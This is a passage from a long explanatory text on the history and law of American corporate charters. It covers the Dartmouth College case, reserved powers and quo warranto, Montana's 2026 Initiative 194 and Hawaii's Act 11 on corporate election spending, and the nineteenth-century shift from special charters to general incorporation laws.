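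On appeal, the trustees relied on a clause of the U.S. Constitution that forbids states to pass laws impairing the obligation of contracts. Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that the charter was a contract. Donors had given money on the understanding that the trustees would run the college under the charter's terms, and the legislature could not rewrite those terms. Marshall also had to find that the college was a private corporation, because a state can reorganise a public one, such as a town, largely as it likes.

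The ruling protected business investors in the same way. A legislature might let a bridge company charge five cents and then cut the toll to two once the bridge is up. The subscribers could have kept their money or asked for better terms before building, but they cannot move the bridge afterwards. If they expect such a cut, they will not subscribe at all. But the ruling also made a charter that legislators had granted carelessly, or as a favour to their friends, just as hard to change as a good one.

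### The reserved power

Justice Joseph Story wrote in the same case that if a legislature wanted authority over a charter after granting it, that authority "must be reserved in the grant". The highest court of Massachusetts had taken this view in an earlier case. A clause or statute that keeps the legislature's right to alter or repeal a charter is called a reserved power.

A general statute in New York made every charter the legislature granted from 1828 on "subject to alteration, suspension, and repeal, in the discretion of the legislature", even if the charter did not mention this power. The state's 1846 constitution allowed the legislature to alter or repeal general incorporation laws too, and an 1850 railroad law let the legislature dissolve any company formed under that law at any time.

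The U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. State* (1872) shows what New York could do with this power. In 1852 the city of Rochester agreed to buy $300,000 of stock in a new railroad that would run 50 miles south to Portage. Other investors subscribed $677,500. The city could appoint four of the thirteen directors, which matched its 31 percent of the subscribed stock. The city paid in full, but the others paid only $255,200 and forfeited the rest of their shares. The company abandoned the line after about 18 miles. Rochester now held 54 percent of the stock but could still appoint only four directors.

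In 1867 the legislature changed the formula so that the city could appoint one director for every $42,855.57 of its stock, which came to seven. The private stockholders rejected this and elected nine directors as before. They argued that the original arrangement was a contract protected by *Dartmouth College*. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that a charter was a contract, and that a company formed by filing papers had the same protection as one with its own act. But it held that New York's reserved power was one of the contract's terms, so the legislature had not broken the contract by using it.

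The 1867 law was a mild use of the power, because it only restored the balance investors had agreed to. Other cases went further. In *Sherman v. Smith*, the court let New York make bank shareholders personally liable for their bank's debts, even though the bank had organised under a law that exempted them. In 1882 the court upheld a Massachusetts law that repealed the charter of a Boston freight railway and let a new company take over its route. The old company's shareholders lost the right to run a railway but kept their property, and the new company had to pay for any tracks it took.

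The reserved power therefore solved most of the problem that *Dartmouth College* had created, at least for charters granted after a state adopted it. It also reduced the need for fixed terms, since the legislature no longer had to wait for a charter to expire. But a company with a fixed term has to persuade legislators to renew its charter, whereas under a reserved power its critics have to persuade them to change or revoke it. A company with influential friends can therefore survive for decades even though the legislature has the power to dissolve it.

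### A second bridge over the Charles River

A state could also ruin a company without changing its charter. In 1785 Massachusetts chartered a company to build a toll bridge between Boston and Charlestown, and later extended its right to collect tolls to 70 years. The bridge was very profitable. In 1828 the legislature chartered another company to build the Warren Bridge, less than 100 yards away at the Charlestown end. The new company had to stop charging tolls once its investors had recovered their costs, or after six years at most. Once the Warren Bridge was free, few people would pay to cross the old one.

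The Charles River Bridge company argued that its charter implied a promise that the state would keep competitors away, though none was written. A right to collect tolls, it said, was worth little if the state could open a free bridge beside it. In *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837), Chief Justice Roger Taney rejected the argument. He held that courts should read public grants narrowly and that a company gets only what its charter clearly gives it. He worried that old turnpike companies would otherwise claim implied monopolies and hold up the railroads being built along the same routes.

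Story, dissenting, thought investors would stop paying for public works if a state could destroy their investment as soon as it succeeded. His fear was reasonable, but investors could protect themselves by asking for an express promise, as many bridge companies already had. After 1837, promoters who wanted a monopoly had to ask for it openly, which gave legislators and rivals a chance to object.

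Chartering a competitor is in some ways an easier remedy than revoking a charter, since the state does not need to prove that the first company did anything wrong. It works against high tolls, but it would do little for a legislature worried about the size or political influence of companies in general.

### How quo warranto works

If a company has broken its charter, the state can go to court instead. The traditional action is quo warranto, Latin for "by what authority". In a typical American case it went as follows:

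1. The attorney general decided whether to sue. Private people could bring him a complaint and supply much of the case, in which event he sued "on the relation of" those people. In the Rochester dispute, he sued on behalf of the seven directors whom the city had appointed.
2. He filed a document accusing the company, or its officers, of using a power they did not have or of breaking the charter's conditions.
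3. The defendants answered by showing where their authority came from, usually the charter or a statute. If the accusation was that the company had failed in a duty, the state had to describe the failure precisely.
4. The court decided, and the losing side could appeal.
5. If the state won, the court could forbid the company to use the disputed power, remove officers who had no right to their posts, or take away the charter. A company that lost its charter had to wind up, as it would at the end of a fixed term.

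It is hard to know how often states brought these suits or won them, because nobody kept a national register and trial courts decided many of them without publishing an opinion. In three New York suits, the Utica Insurance Company had to stop banking, the Manhattan Company lost nothing, and Rochester's railroad lost only the directors elected by its private stockholders. Published appeals like these probably overrepresent difficult cases, because a company with no defence had little reason to appeal. States later used the same kind of action against the sugar and oil trusts, with more dramatic results.

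Courts have good reason to hesitate before revoking a charter, because closing a company also hurts employees, customers and shareholders who had no part in the wrongdoing. In 2020 New York's attorney general sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group chartered in the state in 1871, and accused its leaders of misusing its money. In 2022 a judge let much of the case continue but dismissed the request for dissolution, mainly because the alleged misconduct had hurt the association and its members more than the public, and the state could seek milder remedies.

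States end the legal existence of many companies every year, mostly for failing to file reports or pay fees. A company can usually regain its status by filing the overdue reports and paying the overdue fees. These revocations are routine and only require an official to check whether a form or payment arrived. Revocation is rare when a court has to judge a large business's conduct.

### How Montana's Initiative 194 reached the ballot

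In November 2026 Montana's voters approved a law that takes away the power of almost every corporation in the state to spend money on elections. A company that spends anyway forfeits legal privileges.

In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on election spending by corporations and unions acting independently of candidates. In 2012 it applied that ruling to Montana's century-old ban and struck it down by five votes to four, according to KTVH's *Supporters submit proposed ballot measure to cut off corporate political spending*. Independent groups spent more than $4 billion on the 2024 federal elections, almost 12 times the 2008 figure, according to the Associated Press's *New Hawaii law targets corporate influence in politics after Citizens United ruling* (2026).

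Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, proposed that states stop trying to regulate corporate political spending and instead change the powers they grant corporations. Jeff Mangan, Montana's former commissioner of political practices, founded the Transparent Election Initiative to put the idea to voters.

Its first draft was an amendment to the state constitution that would have withdrawn all the powers of "artificial persons" and then granted back everything except power over elections. Montana requires voters to decide each substantive constitutional change separately, and the attorney general, Austin Knudsen, ruled that the draft combined several. He also cited an estimate that defending it would cost taxpayers between $50,000 and $500,000, according to Flathead Beacon's *Anti-Dark Money Group Challenges Montana AG, Defends Ballot Initiative* (2025). Mangan's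 group asked the Montana Supreme Court to overrule him, and in January 2026 the court ruled against the draft.

The group tried again with a new constitutional amendment, CI-135. This time the court rejected Knudsen's attempt to disqualify it, but the two sides fought over how to describe it on the ballot. Knudsen wanted to call it a prohibition on corporate spending, while the group wanted to say that it set the scope of corporate powers. Riquelmy reports in *Montana SupCo certifies ballot measure on corporate election spending* that Justice James Jeremiah Shea compared the dispute to arguing over whether a glass is half full or half empty, and found neither description misleading. But he removed a sentence that might have made voters think the measure revoked constitutional rights.

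The version voters approved on November 3, Initiative 194, is an ordinary statute along the same lines. Hansen, in *Lawsuit challenges newly passed initiative to limit corporations’ political spending*, put its support at 65 percent a few days after the election. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### What the initiative takes away

The Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)* gives the full text. It defines an artificial person as any entity that gets its existence, legal status or limited liability from Montana law, including non-profits, trusts and partnerships. The law also covers foreign corporations, those chartered in another state or country, if they do business or hold property in Montana. Paying for a political campaign in the state counts as doing business there.

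None of these entities may now spend "money or anything of value" to support or oppose a candidate, a party, a political committee or a ballot measure. Individuals can still spend as they like, and political committees can continue their lawful activities. The law also exempts genuine news and commentary, unless a party, candidate or committee controls the publisher.

Like New York's 1828 statute, the initiative relies on a reserved power. Its opening findings declare that companies accepted their legal status subject to the state's continuing authority, and that none has a permanent right to any particular power.

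Suppose a hardware company in Billings buys $20,000 of leaflets on credit to oppose a local tax. Two things follow under the initiative.

First, the purchase is void, so neither side can enforce it. The printer cannot argue that he relied on the company's promise, and if he has already delivered the leaflets, he may be unable to sue for payment. This is the harshest form of the old ultra vires rule, which Britain and Delaware gave up largely because it punished outsiders.

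Second, the company loses its "charter privileges", including limited liability, perpetual duration and the right to continue under its own name. A customer hurt by a falling shelf might then be able to sue the shareholders personally. To be reinstated, the company must give up the full $20,000, promise to comply in future and meet any other conditions the state sets. The initiative does not specify who receives the money. It also does not distinguish between $20,000 and $20 million, or between deliberate and careless breaches. The secretary of state must, however, write rules that give companies notice and a hearing.

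A company from another state would probably lose much less, because the forfeiture applies only to privileges that Montana law confers.

| Consequence | Company chartered in Montana | Company chartered in Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Contract for campaign spending | Void | Void |
| Shareholders' limited liability | Forfeited | Probably kept, because it comes from Delaware law |
| Perpetual duration and name | Forfeited | Probably kept |
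| Suit by Montana's attorney general for an injunction or the money spent | Possible | Possible |

The heaviest penalty therefore falls on local businesses and charities, though the initiative's supporters mostly talk about large corporations and national groups. A Montana company willing to risk the penalty could reduce its exposure by reincorporating in Delaware. An injunction could still stop spending by a company chartered in either state, but only if the attorney general sued in time.

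An owner can also get around the limit by paying himself a dividend from the company and giving the money to a political committee in his own name. This is easy for a company with a single growth-maximizing owner but impractical for one with 50,000 shareholders who disagree about politics. The initiative forbids the company itself to support a committee, although Akintola, in *Lawsuit Challenges Montana's New Ban on Corporate, Union, and Nonprofit Spending*, thinks companies will have to send their money through committees. The initiative also does not restrict lobbying, so companies can still press legislators to repeal it.

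### Whether a state can withhold the power to spend

Supporters of the initiative start from Marshall's description of a corporation in the Dartmouth case as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". A corporation has only the powers its creator gives it. A state may decline to give a power, and under its reserved power it may take one back. *Citizens United* concerned a law that forbade corporations to do something they already had the power to do. Supporters say that if a corporation has no power to spend on elections, the First Amendment has nothing to protect. The Center for American Progress's paper argues that "without the power to do so, the right to do so has no meaning", as quoted in KTVU's *New Hawaiian law limits corporate spending on politics*.

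Opponents reply that the state is banning speech under another name. In *Montana Adopts Ballot Initiative to Ban Corporate Election Spending*, the law firm Holtzman Vogel Baran Torchinsky points out that *Citizens United* does not allow restrictions on independent spending based on the speaker's corporate identity. For ballot measures, the firm relies on *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that barred companies from spending on most referendums.

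*Bellotti* is awkward for the initiative's supporters because an argument close to theirs lost in that case. Justice William Rehnquist, in dissent, quoted Marshall's description of the corporation and argued that a state that grants corporations perpetual life and limited liability may reasonably keep them out of politics. The majority instead asked whether the law restricted speech that the First Amendment protects, and it thought the value of speech about a referendum did not depend on who was speaking.

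In *Citizens United*, an even closer precedent, the majority acknowledged that states give corporations special advantages, such as limited liability and perpetual life, but said a state cannot require them to give up First Amendment rights in exchange. Montana's initiative names the same two advantages and takes them away from a company that spends money on an election. It also calls the lack of political spending power a "condition" of corporate status.

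Supporters can answer that a condition takes away a right the company would otherwise have, while their law only defines what the company is. This distinction is somewhat persuasive for a corporation that Montana is about to create. It is less persuasive for one that has been spending lawfully on elections for 15 years and would lose its shareholders' protection if it continued. It is least persuasive for a company created by Delaware, because Montana did not define that company's powers. States once had broad authority to exclude corporations created elsewhere, but the Supreme Court has limited it. In 1922 the Court held that Arkansas could not cancel a company's licence to do business for using its right to sue in federal court.

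The opponents' case looks considerably stronger under current law. The reserved power answers a company's objection that the state has broken a contract, but not an objection based on another part of the Constitution. For example, *Miller v. State* would not have settled whether New York could use its 1828 statute to forbid companies to print criticism of the governor.

A defeat for Montana would not necessarily threaten older kinds of charter limits. A cap on a company's assets or a ban on its owning a bank restricts business, not speech, and courts usually give legislatures much more freedom to regulate business. The U.S. Supreme Court could also narrow *Citizens United*, which it decided by a single vote, but lower courts have to follow the ruling in the meantime.

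### Hawaii's law and the lawsuits

Hawaii acted before Montana, when Governor Josh Green signed Act 11 on May 14, 2026. The law takes effect on July 1, 2027. Like Montana's initiative, it denies companies, partnerships and non-profits the power to spend on candidates or ballot measures, applies to out-of-state companies and exempts the news media. Akintola counts at least 15 other states where legislators have considered similar bills.

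Two federal lawsuits challenge Act 11. The Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, a think tank, sued in June, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, sued in September. The Chamber's announcement, *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026), accuses the state of a sweeping ban on political speech. Both plaintiffs want a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the cases continue.

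Judge Leslie Kobayashi is presiding over both cases. She heard arguments in the think tank's suit on October 13 and decided to rule on the Chamber's request from the written briefs alone. *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), written for a group that supports the law, lists no ruling on either request as of November 13.

In Montana, opponents sued in federal court less than 48 hours after the initiative passed. *Lawsuit Challenges Montana Anti-Dark Money Initiative Days After Voters Approve It* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs include a free-market think tank called the Frontier Institute, two conservative family organisations and the state Republican Party. They argue that the law violates freedom of speech, association and the press, and that its definitions are too vague for anyone to know what it forbids.

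Some of their worries concern ordinary activities. The Frontier Institute publishes scorecards on legislators and analyses of proposed laws. Its president, Kendall Cotton, told Hansen that an organisation could lose its legal status for posting an opinion on Facebook about a local property tax. The Republican committee thinks the law might forbid its newsletter. It is uncertain whether a court would go that far, but a small charity might reasonably stay silent rather than take the risk.

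Both states have had trouble finding officials who want to defend these laws. The Hawaii attorney general's office opposed Act 11 when it was a bill, partly because it expected the law to be difficult and expensive to defend. The office has since opposed the Chamber's request and asked the court to dismiss the Grassroot Institute's case. But the attorney general, Anne Lopez, leaves office in December. In *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, Fukumoto (2026) urges state senators to ask her likely successor for his position.

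Montana's attorney general, Knudsen, is responsible for suing companies that violate I-194, but he thinks the law is unconstitutional. O'Neil (2026), in *Knudsen won't defend I-194's constitutionality*, reports that he will enforce it until a court rules but will not defend it in court. An attorney general in that position could comply with the law and still bring very few cases.

The most recent related ruling concerns a Michigan campaign finance law that voters passed with 81 percent support the same day Montana voted on its initiative. On December 2, a federal judge temporarily stopped the state from treating the Mackinac Center, a think tank, as a political committee under the law. The judge thought the center was likely to succeed on its First Amendment claim, according to CBS News' *Federal judge grants temporary restraining order to Mackinac Center against Proposal 2*. Michigan's law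 limits donations and requires disclosure but does not redefine corporate powers, so the order is only weak evidence of how a court will treat Montana's initiative.

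## How American states replaced special acts with general laws

A legislature that grants charters one at a time has to write its limits into each one, and it can leave them out for its friends. A general law sets the same terms for everyone who files. But for much of the nineteenth century, many American states used both methods at once, so a company that disliked the general law's limits could ask for a special charter without them. Historians disagree about why the states opened incorporation to everyone and why many took another generation to stop granting special charters.

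### The first general laws

By 1808 New York had chartered only three manufacturing companies. In the next two years, while trade restrictions kept out British goods, it chartered 25, and in 1811 it passed its general law. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog post, the law covered makers of textiles, glass, metal and paint. Hilt writes that, besides limiting capital and duration, the law allowed no more than nine directors, all of whom had to own stock and live in New York, and gave shareholders one vote per share.

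Ohio (1812), New Jersey (1816) and Illinois (1824) copied much of this law. Ohio gave large shareholders fewer votes per share, and Illinois made shareholders personally liable for the company's debts. All three states later repealed their laws, New Jersey after only three years, and nobody seems to have established why. From 1833 to 1836 New York was again the only state with a general law for manufacturers.

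Pennsylvania passed a general incorporation law in 1836, but only for companies that made iron with coke or mineral coal. They needed at least $100,000 of capital, the most that New York allowed. Michigan's law of 1837 made all shareholders liable without limit. Connecticut's law of the same year was the first that neither listed the permitted industries nor fixed how long a company could last, though it required each company to send the state an annual report.

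In 1838 New York extended the idea to banks. People called the new system free banking because anyone could open a bank. The state still regulated the banks, including by requiring them to deposit bonds or mortgages as security for the notes they issued. In a summary of their research for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the economic historians Naomi Lamoreaux and John Wallis write that New York and Massachusetts opened banking after a backlash against political favouritism in bank charters. In other states, politicians kept the power to choose who could open a bank.

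### Special charters under a general law

Most states passed their first lasting general law for manufacturers between 1845 and 1860. The share of Americans living in a state or territory with one rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, by Hilt's count. But companies did not stop asking for special charters. Butler gives figures for several places where both routes were open:

| Place and period | Formed under general laws | Formed by special act |
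|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 1848–1871 | 143 | 1,130 |
| New Jersey, 1858–1875 | 361 | 1,455 |
| New England, 1863–1875 | 2,185 | 2,390 |

The New England total combines industries that used the general laws at different rates. Almost 65 percent of the region's manufacturing and mining companies used them, so most of the special charters there must have gone to railroads, banks and other businesses.

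Companies had good reasons to seek special charters. Some general laws made directors personally liable for certain debts, which special charters rarely did. A special charter could also free a company from limits on its capital or debts, or from the duty to publish annual reports. Some charters let a company issue stock in exchange for property, and some exempted it from taxes that its competitors paid. A company with its own charter was also safer from future legislatures, which could tighten a general law with one vote but would have needed many acts to tighten every special charter.

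Butler compares the legislators to a monopolist who sells two versions of a product. Small firms could get a restrictive charter cheaply by filing for it, while larger firms, which gained more from incorporating, had to bargain for a better one. In his view, legislators accepted general laws mainly because those laws satisfied critics and still let legislators sell special charters, which were more lucrative.

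His account explains why the general laws stayed out of date for so long. Lawyers could write new business practices into special charters, so the most influential companies had little reason to press for changes in the general law. Its limits applied only to companies that could not get a special charter from the legislature.

### Constitutional bans on special charters

The surest way to end special charters was to take away the legislature's power to grant them. Louisiana did this in its 1845 constitution, which banned special acts of incorporation for businesses.

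New York tried a weaker rule in 1846, allowing a special charter only if the legislature judged that a general law could not achieve the company's purpose. Legislators often judged that it could not, and in 1872 the governor was still asking for stricter limits on their power to grant special charters. Wisconsin adopted a similar rule in 1848, but its legislature then granted nearly eight special charters for every company that incorporated under the general laws. Illinois replaced its partial ban with a complete one in 1870, and Wisconsin did the same in 1871.

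By Butler's count, 19 of the 37 states had completely banned special charters by about 1875, the date historians often give for their end. The other 18 still accepted them in some form. In Delaware they remained the most popular way to incorporate until the late 1890s, and New York granted one to General Electric in 1892. The year 1875 is still a useful marker, because special charters for ordinary businesses became much rarer in New York and New England soon afterwards.

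### How strict the general laws were

Before Hilt's study, historians tended to generalise about these laws from a few examples. The laws are hard to find because some legislatures called the new bodies associations, joint stock companies or "private associations and partnerships" rather than corporations. Hilt searched each state's session laws and legal codes up to 1860 and found eight general laws for manufacturers that were missing from Hamill's list, including Ohio's from 1812 and Georgia's from 1847.

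He then took the 27 laws in force in 1860 and recorded whether each one contained any of 15 restrictions, in four groups:

- Three concerned how the company governed itself. The law might require a president, fix the size of the board or prescribe a voting system.
- Six protected creditors, for example by limiting debt or forbidding loans to stockholders.
- Five gave the state some control over the business. These were a fixed term, a maximum capital, an exact list of industries, a rule that some directors live in the state, and the loss of a charter that a company had not used within two years.
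- The last recorded whether the law excluded non-white people or let an official refuse an application.

The table shows the average number of restrictions in each region's laws.

| Region | Laws | Governance (of 3) | Creditors (of 6) | State control (of 5) | Exclusion (of 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | 3 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Mid-Atlantic | 4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
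| Midwest and West | 11 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 6.5 |
| South | 9 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

Pennsylvania, Illinois, Missouri and Tennessee had the strictest laws, with ten restrictions each. Iowa and North Carolina had the loosest, with two each. Hilt warns that these totals are only a rough guide, because a requirement that a company have a president counts as much as a limit on its capital.

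Most states stopped restricting which industries manufacturers could enter well before they stopped limiting how long a company could last. By 1860 only three of the 27 laws still contained an exact list of industries, but 20 still fixed a company's duration. (Hilt's paper gives the second figure as 24 percent of the laws, which must be a misprint for 74 percent, because his regional figures add up to 20 laws.) The average term was 39.5 years, about twice what New York had allowed in 1811.

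Neighbouring states could also make opposite choices. Iowa's 1847 law let even one person form a corporation, exempt his private property from its debts and run it however he liked, though only for 20 years. Wisconsin's 1849 law gave stockholders unlimited liability and one vote each, however many shares they owned. Wisconsin dropped both rules in 1858. Ohio also adopted unlimited liability in 1852 and dropped it two years later.

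### Why Southern laws had fewer restrictions

Southern laws left companies unusually free to govern themselves. Alabama and Mississippi did not require a board of directors. But several Southern states restricted who could use their laws. Georgia's applied to "free white citizens", although they could take on other associates. In Mississippi the governor could refuse any application if he thought it expedient, and Louisiana and Virginia gave judges similar discretion. Maryland, a border state that Hilt groups with the mid-Atlantic, barred free Black people from forming corporations.

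Hilt suggests that Southern legislators saw less need to control what corporations did because they could control who formed them. He found that Southern laws had about 1.5 fewer governance restrictions than those of other states with similar experience of corporations, so the gap does not seem to be due only to the South having less experience and passing its laws later. Southern laws did not clearly differ from those of other states on state control.

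His explanation is plausible for Georgia and Mississippi, but it is incomplete. Only five of the nine Southern laws contained any exclusion. At least three of the other four also had four or fewer restrictions, so their legislators had been permissive without reserving the right to turn people away. Tennessee's law, by contrast, was as strict as Pennsylvania's.

### Hostility to privilege

The best-known explanation for general incorporation is political. Supporters of Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, attacked special charters as favours to the rich and well connected. Lamoreaux and Novak's *Introduction*, an essay on the corporation's place in American democracy, traces the general laws to this demand for fairer access. If that was the main cause, we would expect states to have passed these laws once Jackson's Democrats came to power, and mostly where Democrats held the legislature.

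The dates only loosely fit the idea that Democrats were responsible for general laws. Between 1829 and 1845, just three states passed general laws for manufacturers, and Illinois repealed one. According to Hilt, Democrats had a majority in 67 percent of the upper houses and 57 percent of the lower houses when states passed general laws. But they controlled both houses in only 48 percent of cases, and they won many elections in those years anyway.

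Jacksonian ideas did not lead to any particular kind of law either. Many Democrats disliked corporations in general, and especially limited liability. Iowa's Democratic legislature weakened corporate privilege by giving it to everyone, while Wisconsin's, also Democratic, made it less attractive. Hostility to privilege helps explain why voters wanted change, but they had wanted it for years before most states acted.

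### The debt crisis of the 1840s

In the 1830s state governments borrowed heavily to pay for canals, railroads and banks. These projects accounted for about $170 million of the $198 million that the states owed in 1841, according to *The Political Economy of Corporate Charters* (Cohn, 2010). Legislators often put the borrowed money into companies they had chartered. If a company did well, its dividends paid the interest and voters got a canal without higher taxes, but if it failed, taxpayers owed the money.

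Indiana's legislators wanted a canal across the middle of the state. To win enough votes, the canal's promoters added so many smaller projects for other districts that people called the plan "mammoth." Indiana defaulted in the early 1840s, as did seven other states and one territory.

Lamoreaux and Wallis (2020), in *Economic Crisis, General Laws, and the Mid-Nineteenth-Century Transformation of American Political Economy*, argue that the defaults overcame politicians' resistance to reform. Delegates to Indiana's constitutional convention blamed the way the legislature worked. In the year before the state ratified its new constitution, its general assembly passed 550 acts, about half of them for particular local governments and nearly 40 percent for particular people or organisations. The 1851 constitution banned special acts on a long list of subjects, including corporate charters, and required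 laws to be general and uniform throughout the state. Indiana was the first state to require this, and almost all the others eventually copied it.

If this account is right, the states with the worst debts should have restricted special charters first. Cohn names eight states that repudiated some or all of their debts and three (New York, Ohio and Alabama) that barely avoided default. The table lists these eleven states with Hilt's dates for general laws and Butler's dates for constitutional restrictions.

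| State | General law for manufacturers | Constitutional restriction on special charters |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | 1848 | Complete ban, 1845 |
| New York | 1811 | Partial ban, 1846 |
| Illinois | 1849 (after an earlier repeal) | Partial ban, 1848; complete ban, 1870 |
| Michigan | 1837 | Complete ban, 1850 |
| Ohio | 1846 (after an earlier repeal) | Complete ban, 1851 |
| Indiana | 1852 | Complete ban, 1851 |
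| Maryland | 1852 | Partial ban, 1851 |
| Alabama | 1852 | Complete ban, 1867 |
| Pennsylvania | 1836 | Complete ban, 1873 |
| Florida | 1852 | None by 1875 |
| Mississippi | 1857 | None by 1875 |

Seven of the eleven states had restricted special charters by 1851. Of the other 20 states, only Iowa, Wisconsin and California had done so, and all three had just written their first constitutions. This is strong evidence that the debt crisis set off the first round of bans. In four of the seven (Louisiana, Illinois, Indiana and Maryland), the general law followed the constitution within three years.

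There were exceptions. Pennsylvania had one of the worst debt problems but waited until 1873. Cohn thinks this may be because it drew income from corporations. She reports that Southern politicians blamed the crisis on dishonest bank promoters and resolved to stop borrowing, which let them leave special charters alone.

The debt crisis can't explain the laws of 1811 to 1837, which came before it. It also doesn't explain why Massachusetts and Connecticut eventually stopped granting special charters too, even though they never banned them. But the evidence supports the argument in *States, Not Nation* (Lamoreaux and Wallis, 2021) that the most important changes came from the states in the mid-nineteenth century, long after the founders wrote the federal Constitution.

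### Competition between the states

Butler argues that legislators gave up granting special charters, which had served them so well, because they lost their monopoly. At first, a company usually had to operate in the state that chartered it, so its owners had to accept that state's terms or move. Railroads then made it easier to do business across state lines, and the Supreme Court's 1869 decision in *Paul v. Virginia* made it legally safer.

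Virginia won that case. The court let the state impose special conditions on insurers from other states because it did not regard insurance as interstate commerce. But lawyers concluded that a state could not exclude a company that did engage in interstate commerce. In 1875 New Jersey passed a broad general law that let people incorporate there wherever they lived or did business. Once a New York company could incorporate cheaply in New Jersey, Butler argues, it had much less reason to pay New York's legislators for a special charter.

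His theory predicts that special charters would fade after 1869, and especially after 1875, even in states with no ban. Massachusetts and New York fit this well. Neither had a complete ban, and both largely stopped granting special charters soon after 1875.

Other dates are hard to reconcile with Butler's explanation. All 27 of the general laws in Hilt's study came before 1860, and 14 of the 19 complete bans came before 1869. Butler replies that constitutional conventions imposed the bans, seven of them in a state's first constitution, whereas he is explaining why legislators gave up the power by choice. The distinction is fair, but something else must then explain the bans. The change after 1875 also came a little too soon for his explanation. By Butler's own account, New Jersey earned little from out-of-state companies until after 1888, so it can't have taken much business from New York's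 legislators in the late 1870s, though the threat of losing business may have been enough.

Competition between states could also delay general laws. The five states on Hilt's list that still had no general law in 1860 were Maine, New Hampshire, Rhode Island, Delaware and South Carolina. All are on the Atlantic coast, and all but South Carolina are small. By 1840 the states without general laws had granted about 12 business charters for every 10,000 people, compared with about five in the states that adopted them. Hilt suggests that small states feared losing businesses to large neighbours, so they gave out special charters freely, which left their companies with less need of a general law.

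### A chain reaction

Cohn combines the debt crisis with competition between states in what she calls a tipping model. States hit hard by the crisis adopted general incorporation first, to calm angry voters. Their neighbours then adopted it too, for fear of losing businesses and jobs, which put pressure on the next group of states. The model predicts that a state will act sooner if the crisis hit it hard, if its neighbours have acted, and if many businesses there or in neighbouring states want charters.

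Cohn tests this link between the two explanations with data from 1840 to 1915. But most of her dates mark a constitutional provision, which could come decades after a state's first general law. She dates Vermont to 1913 and Virginia to 1902, whereas Hilt found general laws for manufacturers in those states in 1851 and 1854, respectively. A factory owner thinking of moving to Vermont would have had much more reason to care whether he could file for a charter than whether the constitution also stopped the legislature from granting special ones. Her regressions are therefore better evidence about the spread of constitutional bans than about the spread of access to incorporation.

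Hilt's dates also count against the model. New Hampshire and Rhode Island border Massachusetts, and Delaware borders Pennsylvania, Maryland and New Jersey. Their businesses could easily have moved to a state with a general law, so under the model these states should have been among the first to switch to general laws, but they were among the last.

Different explanations fit different parts of the period. Wartime shortages probably led to the earliest laws, and the debt crisis probably led to most of the constitutional restrictions of 1845 to 1851. Competition seems to have mattered most near the end, when fewer companies wanted the special charters that some legislators could still grant.

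### What wider access did

It is hard to show that general incorporation made an economy grow. Comparing states with and without general laws would probably understate the effect, because the states without them already granted special charters freely.

Lamoreaux and Wallis write in the Cato Institute summary that open entry into banking brought more credit and significant economic benefits to New York and Massachusetts, though the summary gives no estimate. But Massachusetts banking had already grown quickly before 1837, while the state still passed a special act for each bank, so a general law was not the only way to widen access.

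The most detailed measurements come from Russia, which had no general incorporation law before the First World War. In a working paper, Gregg explains that each company needed the Tsar's signature on its charter, which was slow and expensive to get. More than 4,000 firms still incorporated. In *Factory Productivity and the Concession System of Incorporation in Late Imperial Russia*, Gregg (2020) asked which firms incorporated and what they gained.

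Gregg used government censuses of factories from 1894, 1900 and 1908, which she published as the *Imperial Russian Factory Database, 1894-1908* (2020). They record each factory's industry, province, number of workers, revenue and form of ownership. The 1894 and 1908 censuses also record the power of each factory's machines. She could match factories between censuses and so follow the same factory before and after its owners incorporated. Her final analysis covers only European Russia.

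Factories owned by corporations were larger, more mechanised and more productive than other factories, partly because productive factories were more likely to incorporate. But Gregg also found that factories became more productive and added machine power after incorporating, perhaps because the corporate form helped owners raise money for equipment in a country where credit was scarce.

In a published reply also titled *Factory Productivity and the Concession System of Incorporation in Late Imperial Russia*, a critic reports a significant number of mistakes in Gregg's primary data and says they leave her results unsubstantiated. The critic also thinks her comparison is unfair because it does not allow for other differences between corporations and their rivals. Following the same factory over time should deal with differences that stay fixed, such as a good location, but not with those that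 change. For example, an owner may seek a charter because of a plan to buy new machines, and the purchase would then be as much a cause of the charter as a result of it.

Even if Gregg is right, her results may not apply to the United States. She studied firms that incorporated when it was expensive, which they would usually do only if they expected to gain a lot. A general law also brings in small firms that expect to gain only a little, so the average benefit would probably be lower. American firms also had better access to credit than Russian ones. Her study is better evidence that restricting access to incorporation can hold back firms that would have used it well.

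### Access and limits were separate decisions

It is tempting to think of general incorporation as the moment when governments stopped restricting corporations. In fact, legislators had to decide who could have a charter and what it would allow, and they combined the two in every possible way:

| | Few limits | Many limits |
|---|---|---|
| Almost anyone who met the terms could incorporate | Iowa manufacturers after 1847 | Illinois and Missouri manufacturers in 1860 |
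| An official or the legislature could refuse | Mississippi manufacturers after 1857, and many holders of special charters in New Jersey | New York banks before 1838 |

Some states tightened their limits on corporations after passing general incorporation laws. In the 1850s Illinois and Tennessee added capital ceilings to general laws that had none, although Connecticut and Massachusetts were raising theirs.

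Lamoreaux and Wallis argue that general laws made limits on corporations easier to enforce. When each charter was a separate political deal, governments had little real control over corporations, whatever their charters said. The new constitutions reflected voters' resentment of privilege, and the general laws that followed included many restrictions meant to put companies on an equal footing. States also began to regulate large companies by means other than charters, first through commissions that limited railroad rates and later through antitrust laws.

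But ending special acts also changed what companies asked for. Lamoreaux and Wallis point out that businesspeople who had once lobbied for private bills now shared an interest in the content of the general laws, and began to organise and spend money together to influence them.

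## How Britain moved from charters to company registration

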